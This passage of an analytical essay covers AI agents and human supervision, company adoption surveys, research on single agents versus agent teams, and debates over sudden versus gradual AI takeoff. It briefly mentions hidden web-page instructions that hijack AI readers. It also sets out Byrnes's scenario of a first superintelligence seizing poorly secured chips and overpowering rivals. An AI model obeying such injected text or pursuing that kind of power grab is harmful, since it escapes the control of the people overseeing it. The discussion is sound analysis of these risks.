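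ChatGPT Agent's tasks took between five minutes and more than an hour, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI engineers demo ChatGPT Agent handling multi-step tasks* (2025), a summary of an interview with two people who worked on the product. They saw long running times as an advantage and expected tasks to run for several days as reliability improved.

People still did some of the checking. OpenAI trained the agent to ask permission before a purchase or other action with real consequences, and users had to watch it do certain tasks, such as sending an email. OpenAI also trained it to refuse bank transfers. These rules require the most supervision where mistakes would do the most harm, much as the refund example would suggest. They also address a danger that Karnofsky's answer about data collection doesn't cover. A web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack any AI that reads it,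 so just gathering information is risky for a system that can also act.

OpenAI's results give Gwern some support. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets, the agent scored 35.3% in the standard set-up and 45.5% when it could edit the files directly. People scored 71.3%. The ten-point gain came from changing what the same agent could do, so it is cleaner evidence than a comparison between two models. But this is only one test, and one would expect direct access to help with editing spreadsheets.

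By 2026, coding agents such as Codex could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. The length of task that agents can complete has also grown exponentially, by METR's measurements. A person still sets the overall goal, but agents increasingly set the intermediate ones, as in Anthropic's team of planner, coder and evaluator. The evaluator also does the first round of checking, and the person may see only the finished application. After hours of work, an agent gives the person a result and a log they may not have time to read, whereas Karnofsky's tool would have shown them each plan before anything happened.

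### How much work firms hand over

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June, has the best recent figures on firms. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

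That is rapid growth among large companies, but tools remain more common. About 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the business, compared with about 20% for agents. Agents were also concentrated in a few kinds of work. IT was the most common, with 12% of all respondents reporting that they were scaling agents there. In technology companies, 31% reported scaling them in software engineering. Programming suits agents partly because automatic tests can catch many mistakes before anyone relies on the code.

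The survey gives only limited support to the idea that agents win because they save money. Thirty-seven percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, and about 20% said that running costs had restricted their use of AI. Companies may need time to reorganise before they profit from AI, as they did with electricity. Self-reports are also a rough measure, since respondents may disagree about what counts as scaling.

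Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This fits Drexler's picture quite well, because much of what these agents produce is ordinary software that does a limited job. The agents act somewhat like the development services he imagined, making tools that people then use.

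Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which the user hands over a task and expects a result, from augmentation, in which the user learns, asks for feedback or works through several versions. The September 2025 report found automation in 77% of business use through the API, compared with about half of use on the Claude.ai website (Anthropic, 2025). In the January 2026 report, automation still dominated API traffic, while augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on the website.

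In the next edition, augmentation on the website rose from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, while automation in API traffic fell sharply, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so the fall is weak evidence that businesses took work back from the software. The same edition describes automated trading operations in which Claude monitors positions and proposes investments, with people largely absent from the individual exchanges. Karnofsky would have called a program that only proposes investments a tool, but he assumed that a person would read the proposals.

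The figures no longer separate chatting from delegating as clearly. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) groups ordinary chats with conversations in Cowork, its agent for office work, and reports API traffic separately. People can now delegate long jobs without using the API, so the API's share of automated work is no longer a good measure of delegation overall.

### An intern with supervisors

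The tool and agent views matter most in AI research, because an agent that did the research alone could start the self-improvement that Good and Yudkowsky described. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities.

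This agent looks more like Drexler's bounded agent than Yudkowsky's self-improving one. Researchers choose the problem, the agent works on it, and the job ends. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agent's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Because those tasks count as successes, the success rate alone would make the agent look more independent than it is.

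The figure doesn't show how long people will stay involved. An intervention could range from answering a brief question to rescuing a failed experiment. If people step in mainly because the agent gets stuck, better models will remove the need. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People can keep the job of setting priorities even when an agent could do it, but a laboratory that kept people in that job while its rivals let agents choose their own experiments would face the same pressure as the company with one employee to approve 14,400 refunds.

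## Whether one general model beats a team of specialists

A laboratory that hands its research to AI still has to choose between one general agent and several specialised ones. The argument for specialists so far has mostly been about cost. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that specialists learn better. They argue that enlarging a single model won't be enough to reach AGI, and that a system of specialised agents can reach the same accuracy with far less training data. If they are right, general models should eventually lose ground to teams of specialists.

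### How specialists could learn from less data

The argument depends on the dimension of a problem, which is roughly the number of quantities that can vary independently. Suppose a program learns to price houses from examples. If only floor area matters, ten examples spread evenly over the range of floor areas are enough to put every other house close to one of them. If area and age both matter, the same spacing takes 100 examples, and with 20 quantities it takes 10²⁰. With *N* examples in *D* dimensions, the gaps between examples shrink only as *N*^(−1/*D*). If similar inputs have similar answers, the program's error shrinks at about the same rate.

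Liao and colleagues apply this rate to a general model that learns a mixture of *K* kinds of task, where *D* is the dimension of the whole mixture. They compare it with *K* specialists and a router that sends each input to the right one. Each specialist has to learn only its own task, and *d* is the dimension of the hardest. Leaving out constants,

generalist's error = *N*^(−1/*D*)

specialists' error = *K* · *N*^(−1/*d*).

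With ten specialists, *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, a million training examples give the generalist an error of about 0.50, against 0.63 for the specialists. With 100 million examples, the specialists do better, at about 0.25 against 0.40. The errors are equal at about 4.6 million examples. To reduce the error to 0.1, the specialists would need 10¹⁰ examples and the generalist 10²⁰.

The crossing point depends too much on the assumptions to be taken literally. Liao and colleagues start by giving each specialist only *N*/*K* examples, then drop that division when they simplify. Keeping the division moves the crossing to 100 million examples. They also add up the specialists' errors, although only one specialist answers each input. If one averages the errors instead, and still gives each specialist a tenth of the data, the lines cross at about 22 examples. The difference between the exponents remains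 under all these changes, so the argument depends on whether the larger dimension really applies to a general model.

### Whether a general model has to solve the harder problem

Liao and colleagues assume that real-world data lie in separate low-dimensional regions, one for each kind of task. Their specialists benefit fully from this structure. But the generalist's error rate comes from a worst-case result for a learner that assumes nothing about structure and has to cover all 20 dimensions, including places where no data appear.

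Even a simple program could do better than that. Suppose it stores every example and answers each new question by copying the answer to the most similar one. If the ten kinds of task are well separated, the most similar example will nearly always be of the right kind. The program then works from about *N*/10 examples in five dimensions, just as a specialist would, although nobody told it there were ten kinds of task. A neural network learns differently, but there is no obvious reason a large one couldn't find the same structure.

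Liao and colleagues call their second argument the "Average Trap". Training a model on many tasks minimises its average error, and if each task has different ideal weights, the model ends up with a compromise that is ideal for none. A writing program with one fixed length setting would have a similar problem if summaries were best at 50 words and essays at 1,000. But a program that reads the request could choose the length each time, and a large network can likewise treat different inputs differently without changing its weights.

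The proof assumes that each task has its own isolated best set of weights, but elsewhere the paper assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data exactly. Such a model could usually fit every task at once without compromise. Still, researchers have found that training on one task can harm performance on another. Liao and colleagues expect the harm to be mild for closely related tasks and to grow as the tasks become more varied. It seems likely to matter most when a model is small for the range of work it has to do.

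Their main derivation also assumes that different tasks have almost nothing in common. Ngo had objected to Drexler that people use much the same mental faculties for most tasks, and an appendix to the ICML paper partly addresses this. If a fraction γ of each task's structure is shared, and ε is the target error, then the specialists' data needs relative to the generalist's are roughly

*K*^*d* · ε^((1−γ)(*D*−*d*)).

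In the example, with no overlap and a target error of 0.1, the specialists need one ten-billionth as much data as the generalist. With 80% overlap, they need 100 times as much. A strict enough target restores their advantage, and at an error of 0.01 they would need a tenth as much. But most office work relies on language, arithmetic and common knowledge, so a large overlap is plausible, and it could cancel the specialists' advantage at the error rates that businesses accept.

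### The cost of choosing the right specialist

The comparison above assumes that the router always picks the right specialist. Liao and colleagues calculate the loss from routing mistakes separately, multiplying the chance of picking the wrong specialist by how much worse that specialist does. For a neural network router, their estimate of the error rate grows as √(*K*/*M*), where *K* is the number of specialists and *M* is the number of examples used to train the router. Ignoring constants, 100,000 examples would give an error rate of 1% with ten specialists and 10% with a thousand.

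Routing mistakes also do more harm when specialists are narrower. With ten specialists, the penalty under the formula is about 68% of the largest possible loss. If that largest loss is set to 1, a router that was wrong about 21% of the time would cancel the specialists' lead at 100 million examples.

Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of agents, because finer specialisation helps until routing overhead outweighs the gains. However, both terms in their formula rise with *K* if *d* stays the same, so the best number can exceed one only if dividing the work more finely also makes the hardest remaining part simpler. This may be true of tax advice divided by country, but is less likely for a long proof divided among ten mathematicians.

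They also suggest that a router's training data could be practically unlimited, because agents can keep learning from the world. But a single general agent could collect data the same way, and limited data was the main reason for preferring specialists.

### The paper's replies to other views

Some researchers think that enlarging a single model is enough to reach AGI. Liao and colleagues disagree, arguing that almost nobody is fully satisfied with any one model and that each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement. But in their own formula, the specialists' error also falls more slowly as data increases. They add that no single model leads on every benchmark, but this is weak support for specialists because the leader on a given benchmark may be another general model.

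Another objection is that their proposal resembles a mixture of experts, a common design in which a model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues agree that the principle is similar and treat the design's success as support for their proposal. They say that agents go further because they can use tools, work through many steps and form networks of any shape. But a mixture of experts is still one model, whose developer trains the experts together with the router that chooses between them, so its success is good evidence for specialisation but weak evidence that the specialists need to be separate systems.

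Liao and colleagues also respond to studies in which teams of agents failed, blaming the way those teams were organised. In their extended theory, agents pass results to one another and mistakes can spread. If each of ten agents in a chain enlarges an incoming error by 20%, the error ends up about six times its original size. If each removes 20%, only about a tenth remains. They therefore recommend checks after long chains and votes before critical decisions. The advice is sensible, but their theorem predicts an advantage only for well-designed teams, so any failure can easily be blamed on poor design.

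*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the ICML paper, cites the No Free Lunch theorem as a reason to doubt that one model could ever be fully general. According to the theorem, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible tasks. But a team of agents is also a learning method, so the theorem applies equally to teams. The average also includes an enormous number of tasks that have no pattern to learn and that nobody needs done.

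### Teams of agents under test

Experiments can avoid some of these assumptions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
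- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk directly.

The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, set-up and task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers used the same prompts and tools throughout and tried to equalise computation, so that a team couldn't do better just by using more of it. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

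| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all of these, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the difference varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis, like the financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example, divides easily because agents can study news, company filings and operations separately. Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%.

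In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up computation that the team needed for reasoning.

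Coordination takes more turns as a team grows, and the number rises quickly. A single agent took about 7 turns on average, compared with 28 for a centralised team and 44 for a hybrid one. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that a team of ten would take about 157. When they tried teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

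The study's best-known finding is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves a team less to correct while the team's overheads stay the same. But the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The rule depends on how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's score, and this relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same set of tasks. The analysis still finds that systems score higher where the single agent scores higher, but that would be true even if no threshold existed. The 45% figure comes from dividing two estimates, one of which can't be distinguished from zero.

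These experiments also test only part of the theory in the ICML paper, because team members usually ran the same model with different roles. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Debating teams gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members. But the mixed teams combined stronger and weaker general models, not models trained for different jobs. A direct test would train one generalist and several specialists on the same data, with the same total budget, and compare them on the same work.

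### What later studies found

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. The researchers limited the tokens used for reasoning, and each team had to share its limit among its members. With only 100 tokens, debating teams averaged 37% and single agents 29%, but that is too few tokens for either to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39% to 38%. At every budget above the lowest, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best.

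Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything one agent has in front of it, and *M* is a message made from *C*, then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal reader of the full material will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

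Unlike an ideal reader, a real model often overlooks things in long texts. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can catch up, and occasionally win, when a single agent makes poor use of its context. The theorem also assumes that one agent could have had all the material, so it doesn't cover a team that reads more documents than fit in one context window, as financial analysis may sometimes require.

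In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service, with a separate model playing the customer. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shops and telephone problems. In each team, one agent spoke to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. On average, the teams' success rate was 28 points lower than the single agent's. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. With the token limit removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens.

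Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in their test, which makes the team's heavy loss less conclusive. The planning agent never saw descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. The researchers built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. The results also varied with the choice of simulated customer. In the comparison closest to 45%, the team tied under the main simulator and won by ten points under another. The study is therefore better evidence that teams are easy to build badly than that they can't work in customer service.

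Tests of whether teams help weak agents most can mislead, because chance alone can make teams look useful for weak agents and harmful for strong ones. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 50%, but the single agent happens to score 40% in one test and 60% in another. If the team scores 50% both times, it will seem to help by ten points in the first test and hurt by ten in the second. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on a different set of tasks. With that correction, their results were too uncertain to show whether the benefit of a team falls as models improve.

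### How large a useful team can be

Several studies have found that teams stop improving at a modest size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as agents are added. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on logical reasoning fell by about 27% between one agent and eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studies the building of web applications, found that agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. This doesn't show whether teams of that size build the best applications.

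The limit may come from how these teams communicate. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system that kept improving up to 128 agents. Its agents publish what they find, read only a little of what others have published, and build on it, without being assigned jobs. Rival designs gained little or got worse as they grew, which the paper attributes to agents having to read too much. As the ScaleMAS group grew, more of its correct answers combined evidence that different agents had found.

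Adding a broken eighth agent to seven working ones also left the score unchanged at 19.4%, because no part of the job depended on any one agent. Such a group resembles the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues described more than an orchestrator with a few assistants does. But the 128 agents all ran on the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the result doesn't show that many weak agents can beat one strong one.

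Experiments that give a team and a single agent equal computation measure how efficiently the team uses it. Someone with a very hard problem may care more about getting the best answer, or getting it soon, and a team lets them use far more computation at once. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its agents used 15 times as many tokens. On present evidence, a single strong agent is the better default for most work. A team is worth the extra computation when the job divides into parts that need little discussion, or when there is too much material for one agent to read.

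### What companies have chosen to sell

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that reasoned for longer, based on factors such as the difficulty of the question and the tools it would need. This resembles the system in the ICML paper, but the two models differed mainly in reasoning time rather than knowledge. OpenAI also said at the launch that it planned to combine them into one model, which suggests that it didn't see the division as a lasting advantage.

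OpenAI's coding models have moved in a similar direction. The company had sold versions of its general models with extra training for programming. Its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes the new model as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. The new model was therefore more general than its predecessor, though it kept the Codex name used for its coding models. If training on other subjects badly harmed coding, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep the two models separate. Its decision to combine them is only modest evidence against the Average Trap, because maintaining fewer models also saves effort.

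The number of AI products on sale is a poor guide to the number of models behind them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, including their origins, abilities and safety features, but two such products may run on the same weights. A fair count of specialists would have to separate products with their own trained models from those that add instructions and tools to another company's model.

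*Holos* illustrates the difference. Nie and colleagues designed it to host millions of specialised agents because they expect AGI to come from a large population rather than one model. Yet every agent starts from the same template, with the same basic tools and a language model for reasoning. The system then gives each agent a role, a memory and extra tools from a selection of more than 8,000 servers, and assigns stronger models to some agents than to others. Much of the specialisation is therefore in the text and software around the models. This fits Drexler's 2023 view that general models make specialisation easier.

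*The Wealth of Agents* (2026) points out that even very large groups of agents typically come from a single developer, who controls all the members and how they work together. It argues that combining agents from different developers would save each developer from rebuilding what others already have, and that everyone would benefit when one agent improved. Hanson long ago made the same argument for trade between AI projects, but most developers so far seem to prefer keeping control of their agents.

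### How much ability lies outside the weights

The clearest recent example of what software can add to a model comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models.

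The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap came from the harness, the software around the model. But the score depends on how well the model and the harness work together, and there is no general way to divide the credit between them, so the gap doesn't mean that the harness supplied 37% of the ability. A weaker model might have gained almost nothing from the same features, and Astra might have scored much lower with no harness at all.

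This result complicates the case for both sides. One general model scored almost full marks without separately trained specialists, which counts against the claim that specialists are necessary. But testing the model only with the standard harness would have led people to badly underestimate it. Better context management might also remove one of the main reasons for using a team, if Tran and Kiela are right that teams catch up when a single agent handles its context poorly.

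The gap also makes the experiments on teams harder to interpret. It is larger than all but one of the average differences that Kim and colleagues found between single agents and teams, although they used different tests. They kept the prompts identical to make the comparison fair, and acknowledge that they didn't tune them for each model. Whichever side lost under those conditions, team or single agent, might win with better software.

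## The arguments for sudden jumps and for steady progress

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points depending on the software around the model. Some people expect a far larger gain from a change to the learning method itself, enough to take AI from unimpressive to superhuman within months. Others think an invention that powerful would have weaker predecessors, which people would already be using. Most people on both sides think AI could eventually change the world very fast, so they disagree mainly about what will happen just before that.

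### Whether a few insights carry most of the gain

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how "lumpy" progress in AI would be, meaning how much of it would come from a few large discoveries rather than many small ones. The lumpier progress is, the further one project could get ahead by keeping a few discoveries secret. Suppose AGI requires 1,000 insights of equal value. A project that keeps 20 of them secret leads by 2% of the total progress needed. If five insights instead supply 90% of the progress in equal shares, a project that keeps one of those five secret leads by 18%.

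Yudkowsky expected intelligence to depend on a few deep principles, so a team that understood them could overtake much richer rivals. Hanson thought useful insights were many and small, and he takes a similar view of insects in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He suggests that AI researchers might claim to have solved an insect's core functions, but he thinks its intelligence is largely the ability to do many small things reliably in a complicated environment. If so, insect intelligence has no single secret that one laboratory could discover before the others.

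Hanson also argues from economic growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to him, quotes his explanation that growth has been fairly steady because innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". The effects of thousands of small inventions a year average out, whereas an economy that relied on one enormous invention per decade would grow in jumps. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, but Hanson thinks that some time in the next few centuries it will probably go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months. So he accepts that growth can change abruptly by historical standards, but he doubts that one small team could cause this alone.

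The history of language models offers evidence for both sides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, which sounds like Hanson's view. Yet both models use the transformer, a network design simple enough to describe in one short paper, and much of the later gain came from running it on more computing power. The more credit the original design gets for that progress, the lumpier the history looks.

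Even if Hanson is right about the size of insights, progress could still be sudden. Someone who works out the digits of a combination lock one at a time makes steady progress, but the lock stays shut until the last digit. Small insights produce smooth progress only if each is useful before the next arrives.

### The step from apes to people

The main precedent for Yudkowsky's view is the small biological step that put humans far ahead of chimpanzees. If a modest change to a brain could do that, a modest change to an AI might have a similar effect.

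Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI might come to work like a brain, develops this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He points out that the brain's basic design has to be simple enough for our rather small genome to specify, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. People invented farming, science and computers with that one design, unmodified, although none of these had an obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

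Gradualists answer that natural selection did not favour apes for their ability to do science, so easy improvements in that ability could remain unmade for millions of years. But AI companies pay thousands of people to find improvements in useful abilities, and would probably have made the easy ones already. This considerably weakens the comparison between human evolution and AI, provided the companies are looking for the right improvements.

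The human takeoff was also slow at first. People lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and much of the later progress depended on each generation passing its knowledge to the next. Current models already learn from much of that knowledge, so a better "brain" for AI might bring a smaller gain than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

A small change can also have a large effect if it pushes a process past a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. A laboratory could steadily improve its AI's research skills and see nothing unusual until each improvement led, on average, to more than one further improvement. Progress would then look like a sudden jump to anyone who had extrapolated from earlier years, even though the skills behind it had improved smoothly.

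### A new kind of algorithm

Byrnes thinks a jump could happen even without recursive self-improvement. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent, no matter what data, further training or harnesses developers add. Instead, he expects researchers to find what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", an algorithm like the one he believes the human cortex uses. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts in a random state and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how it works. He takes all this as proof that a very powerful learning method exists and that nobody has discovered it yet.

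He would count a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. With current AI, people have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and coordinate such a project. OpenAI's figures for September 2026 partly fit this description. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025, but that high-level research planning was still a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents. One would expect these figures if language models can't plan major projects, but also if they are gradually learning to.

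Byrnes also expects copies of a single AGI design to learn new jobs without humans or other AIs first adapting them to each industry. He compares this to a person learning to control an unfamiliar remote-operated robot, who improves quickly over a few hours without a research project to prepare their brain for it. Economists tend to assume that human engineers will have to do the adapting, and many AI researchers expect AI to take it over.

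He guesses that developers could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that the language models of 2022 needed. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. The whole transition might even happen within one training run.

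The scenario *AI 2027* also has a sharp takeoff, but for a different reason. Bostrom proposed that intelligence improves at a rate equal to the "optimization power" applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI researchers supply optimization power that rises even faster. Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, so a handful of people would be enough. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. Byrnes says *AI 2027* requires millions of person-years for the same progress. Doing two million in two years would take a million researchers, or AIs doing equivalent work.

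Byrnes attributes the short last stretch to how the systems learn. Language models get nearly all their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but, he argues, limits them to what humans already know. Brain-like AI would have to develop its understanding on its own. Children with no grammatical language to copy will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to look useless for a long time. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

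If Byrnes is right, the smooth improvement of language models shows how imitation scales but almost nothing about the method that will replace it. In a July 2026 addition to the essay, he makes the same point about the long series of algorithmic improvements to language models. He thinks people exaggerate these improvements, and that the real gains depend on the models' heavy use of data and computation, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

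The AlphaZero comparison is weaker than it looks, because a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Nobody has a comparable way to practise founding companies or proposing scientific theories. The estimate of one graphics card depends on disputed judgements about what the brain computes, which Byrnes defends elsewhere. His account is hard to test directly because he predicts that the new method will attract little attention until shortly before it matters. His claim about language models is easier to test, and he says we will probably find out "quite soon" whether it is right.

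The essay also bears on whether there will be one AI or many. Because training would be so cheap, Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could build a superintelligence once the method was known, yet he expects the first one to be able to overpower everyone else. Weaker AIs might use up the "free energy" they can recognise, meaning untaken opportunities to gain power, such as poorly secured computer chips, but a much more capable AI would find others. Even if progress came in three or five steps, he argues, at least one step would open up enough new opportunities for the AI that took it to overpower all the earlier ones. This argument assumes that the steps are few and large, which is the point in dispute.

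### The slightly worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known argument for steady progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That version would already transform the world, because it would bring almost as much economic growth and military power as an incredibly intelligent AI. When the incredibly intelligent AI arrived, the world would already have changed, and it would be competing with other systems nearly as good.

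Christiano makes the prediction of steady progress definite by saying that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one. If growth rises to 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years, and then to 100%, the prediction holds, because the economy more than doubles over the first four years. If growth instead stays at 5% a year until the year it reaches 100%, the prediction fails, and people get hardly any economic warning.

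The test measures economic output, but AI could become dangerous before output changes much. A system might be able to break into most of the world's computers while hospitals and builders were still deciding whether to buy it. A failed test would therefore be good evidence that the economy changed suddenly, but weaker evidence that the technology did.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a long debate between the two in 2021, reports that Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson but still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky thought Christiano relied too heavily on investors spotting every good opportunity. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from doubling the economy, so the last and largest step could come while growth still looked normal. The debate led to a bet about AI's progress in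 mathematics.

Christiano's argument works if a slightly worse design gives slightly worse results. Language models have mostly fit this pattern, and people have found uses for models much weaker than the best. But a slightly incomplete version of Byrnes's algorithm might be worse than existing language models at everything it could do, so its developers would have little to sell. The incomplete version would still come before the complete one, but people outside the project would have little reason to notice it.

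A gradualist can ask why nobody has already found such a powerful method if it exists. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still unproven despite a $1 million prize, may turn out to have an elegant proof.

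Suitcases are a poor comparison for AI, because few people were working full time on improving them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, since many brilliant people have tried to prove it, but AI differs in that partial progress can often earn money. That attracts more researchers and makes it less likely that a large gain will go unnoticed. Byrnes considers the human cortex his strongest reply, since it shows that a method capable of such a gain exists, even though researchers haven't found it after decades of work and billions of dollars.

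### What could slow the last stretch

Developers can run an AI faster or make thousands of copies of it. Gradualists argue that they will do so well before the AI reaches human level, to make up for its weaknesses, so some of these advantages will already be in use when it gets there. Byrnes agrees that people would use any single easy improvement early. But he argues that a gradual takeoff needs some other bottleneck that would keep an already impressive new method short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

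One candidate is the time it takes to test ideas. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher choosing which hypothesis to test next. With probability β, the researcher picks the most productive one available. Otherwise the choice is random, and a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive. The chance of choosing a productive one is therefore

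π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a perfect researcher (β = 1) always succeeds and a researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the perfect researcher progresses about 5.3 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches a factor of ten, the ratio between the two values of β, but can't exceed it.

Intelligence doesn't shorten tests in this model. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, but 9.4 when they were 100 times faster, as in software. A researcher can therefore be much better than others and still make slow progress if the tests are slow.

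The ceiling depends partly on the assumptions, and it rises if the superintelligence is compared with a much weaker researcher. The simulated superintelligence was as much as 82 times faster than a researcher who chose almost at random. The model also leaves out that a superintelligence might design quicker experiments or learn more from each one. Luuk accepts that software is largely an exception, and AI research is mostly software. Byrnes expects training runs for brain-like AI to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Testing time is therefore a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's week-long path from protein design to molecular factories, but a weaker reason to doubt a rapid improvement in AI itself.

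### Continuity relative to inputs

Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity avoids some of this dispute because it describes how capability grows relative to inputs, not over calendar time. Suppose capability rises by one unit each time those inputs double. If they double every year, a ten-unit rise takes ten years, but if AI takes over the research and they double every month, it takes ten months. Both cases satisfy the assumption, though DeepMind warns that the faster one could leave very little time to notice problems and respond.

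*Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the DeepMind report, gives evidence for steady progress. Historically, large jumps have been rare in fields where people have worked hard to improve performance. Scores on broad AI tests also tend not to jump. The abilities researchers call "emergent" seem to appear suddenly as models grow, but the summary attributes most of these apparent jumps to how the abilities were measured. For example, a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady improvement in the steps that lead to it.

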